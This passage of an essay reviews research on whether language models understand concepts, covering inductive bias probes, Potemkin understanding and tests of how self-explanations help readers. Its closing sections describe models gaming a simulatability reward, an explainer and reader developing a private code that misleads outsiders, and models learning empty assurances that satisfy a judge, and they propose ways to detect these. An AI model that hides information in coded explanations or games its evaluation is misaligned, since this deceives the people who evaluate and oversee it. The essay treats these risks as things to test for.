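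Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits, to find which law the model's predictions followed. The true law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

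where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. Three of them left out the distance altogether, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. As a control, the researchers applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. It found the correct law every time, so the search was not at fault.

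The general form of this test, which they call an inductive bias probe, works for any subject where the designer can specify the underlying state. In the board game Othello, the state is the position of the pieces. The designer gives each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trains the model on a few labelled games, and looks at its guesses $\hat{y}$ for other games. A model that uses the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position, and should often treat them differently if they don't. For two games $x$ and $x'$, the probe measures

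$$P\big(\hat{y}(x)=\hat{y}(x') \mid \text{same state}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat{y}(x)\neq\hat{y}(x') \mid \text{different states}\big),$$

both rescaled so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary, because a model that gives every game the same label would get a perfect score on the first.

A transformer trained on Othello chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe, below an untrained copy's 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, which it doesn't need to tell apart to predict the next legal move. A compression reward has the same limitation, because it rewards only distinctions that affect the data.

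However, the probe may make the trained model look worse than it is. When Vafa and colleagues trained both models to say which player had more pieces on the board, the one that had learned Othello first was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. Its earlier training had clearly taught it something useful about the board. A designer should measure performance on related tasks as well as running the probe.

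They also ran a small test of three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the orbits of five planets with about 2% of the force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models first had to infer this, and none of the three models is current.

In the main reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the original model's data was tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model started with no information about which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the published model's token representations, they got an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this inaccurately can hardly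 compute distances, or the forces that depend on them.

The researchers replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. The new model still didn't learn Newton's law when it could use the last 100 positions, and instead computed the shape of each ellipse. It computed forces when it could use only the last two. The table shows how accurately they could read each quantity from the model's internal activity.

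| Positions available | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | Force ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The result shows that transformers can represent forces, but the test is weaker than the original. All the planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so position alone determined the acceleration, whereas the masses varied in the first study. Being able to read a quantity from a network also doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe was designed to test.

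The model with 100 positions made better predictions, so on these data a compression reward would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based model would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the designer would have to include such situations in the data before the reward favoured the deeper explanation.

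### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to introduce a pattern they named after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

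Exams work for people, they argue, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. A few well-chosen questions can therefore detect every common human mistake. The same questions may not detect a machine's mistakes if it can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Among concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example, and the same share of those that involved editing one. They got about 28% of the questions on recognising examples wrong. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because it doubles the figure so that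 random guessing would have a failure rate of 100%.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling and the lack of any human comparison. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so we don't know how unusual the gap is. The post also objects to the psychology examples, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. These are fair criticisms, but the post is wrong to halve all three failure rates, since only the first had been doubled. Its author still considers the results some evidence of poor generalisation.

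Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by requiring correct answers to several recognition questions as well as a definition. This improved later performance only modestly. But a model counted as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that gets each question right 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

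Two of their other tests directly measure self-consistency. In one, a model produced an example of a concept and was later asked whether it was an example of that concept. In the other, it answered new questions about a concept and then graded its own answers. The table shows how often five of the nine models contradicted themselves, on a scale where 0 means never and 1 means as often as random guessing would.

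| Model | Contradicted its own examples | Contradicted its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |

Someone who looked only at the first column would think o3-mini was almost perfectly consistent. Rewarding one kind of consistency may therefore fail to reduce another kind of contradiction, so the designer should test for kinds that the reward didn't cover.

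Other studies have found similar gaps. In *CORE* (2025), GPT-4o could usually describe the concepts behind mathematics exercises it had failed because of conceptual errors. *KLEAR* (2026) uses sets of Korean questions that need the same knowledge but demand increasing skill in applying it. For three Korean models, the share of failures due to application rose from 37% at the easiest level to 77% at the hardest. The study also supplied the missing knowledge to see which errors remained. This is a useful control for the fifth step because it distinguishes a system that lacks a fact from one that can't use it.

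The nearest evidence on more recent frontier models comes from *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which set 25 tasks in Minecraft. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 25.5% of its attempts. Helping it identify what it needed to know raised this to 51%, and also helping it discover that knowledge raised it to 60%. The paper counts the remaining 40 points as a failure to apply knowledge. The figure was 41 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures may be too high, because they include every failure that the first two kinds of help didn't fix, even simple slips. Newer models may also do better.

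A system may fail at this step even though it has the ability. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studies models that can answer direct questions about what other people know or believe but do worse when they have to apply that knowledge. Better prompts or further training closed part of the gap. The designer should therefore try a few different prompts before concluding that a system can't use a concept.

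### What a separate reader gains

A good explanation should be useful to someone else. One version of this test measures how well a reader can predict the system's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation $e$. For a new question $x'$, the person either infers what the model will answer, written $h_e(x')$, or decides that the explanation gives no way to tell, written $\bot$. If $M(x')$ is the model's actual answer, precision is

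$$P\big(h_e(x') = M(x') \mid h_e(x') \neq \bot\big).$$

An explanation is more general when it lets the person answer more varied questions. Suppose a model explains that, without air, a heavier ball falls no faster because mass makes no difference. The person can predict the model's answers for balls of any mass, but not for the Moon. If the model then says that a ball with three times the mass lands sooner, the explanation's precision falls. An explanation such as "the laws of physics determine it" has almost no generality because it rules out no answer.

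Readers might have guessed many of the answers without the explanation, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has readers, both people and language models, predict first without it and then with it. If they are right 80% of the time without it and 85% with it, the explanation accounts for only 5 percentage points of their accuracy.

*Self-CTRL* scores a model's explanations of itself through an outside simulator, using the same kind of measure. A model trained on this measure can easily raise its score by becoming more predictable instead of explaining itself better. For example, a model that answers "yes" to everything, and says so, would get a perfect precision score. The training therefore also needs a reward or a test for correct answers.

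A reader can predict the model's answers even when they are false, so the last step should also measure how well the reader predicts the world. As before, the test measures how much the explanation reduces a frozen reader's code length for the data, but the data should now be new cases. Everything else must stay the same with and without the explanation, including the amount of compute the reader can use. If the reader has already been given a physics textbook, even an excellent explanation of how objects fall will barely reduce the code length. An invented world is therefore the best subject here too. The designer should also test an unrelated text of the same length, in case any additional text helps.

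This test can fail completely if the explainer and reader were trained together. Suppose a simulated world follows one of 1,024 possible laws, and training rewards the pair for the bits the reader saves. The two could settle on a private code in which "objects seek their natural place" stands for law number 317. The reader would make excellent predictions, but anyone else who read the explanation would learn something false. Naming one law out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, which even a short, ordinary-looking sentence can carry.

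In an extreme case, Qin and Zhang send only the number of a random seed, which is useless to a reader with a different model.

A designer can detect a private code by rewording the explanation and by testing it on other readers. The table gives invented figures for the bits saved.

| Reader | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the explainer | 400 | 20 |
| Never involved in training | 15 | 15 |

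If the readers are equally capable, an ordinary explanation should save roughly the same amount in all four cells, but here nearly all the saving depends on one reader and one wording.

The test needs at least one reader that played no part in training, preferably a model from a different developer. An explainer rewarded through a particular reader can learn phrases that happen to push that reader towards the right predictions, even if the reader is frozen during training, much as a model can learn which empty assurances satisfy a judge.

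Using the same model to write and evaluate explanations doesn't necessarily inflate the scores if nobody trained it for the purpose. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations to reconcile apparent contradictions, then both it and Gemma-4-31B judged them. GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings ranged from 5.5 points below Gemma's to 3.5 points above. These ratings measured quality, so they are only indirect evidence of how many bits an explanation would save a reader.
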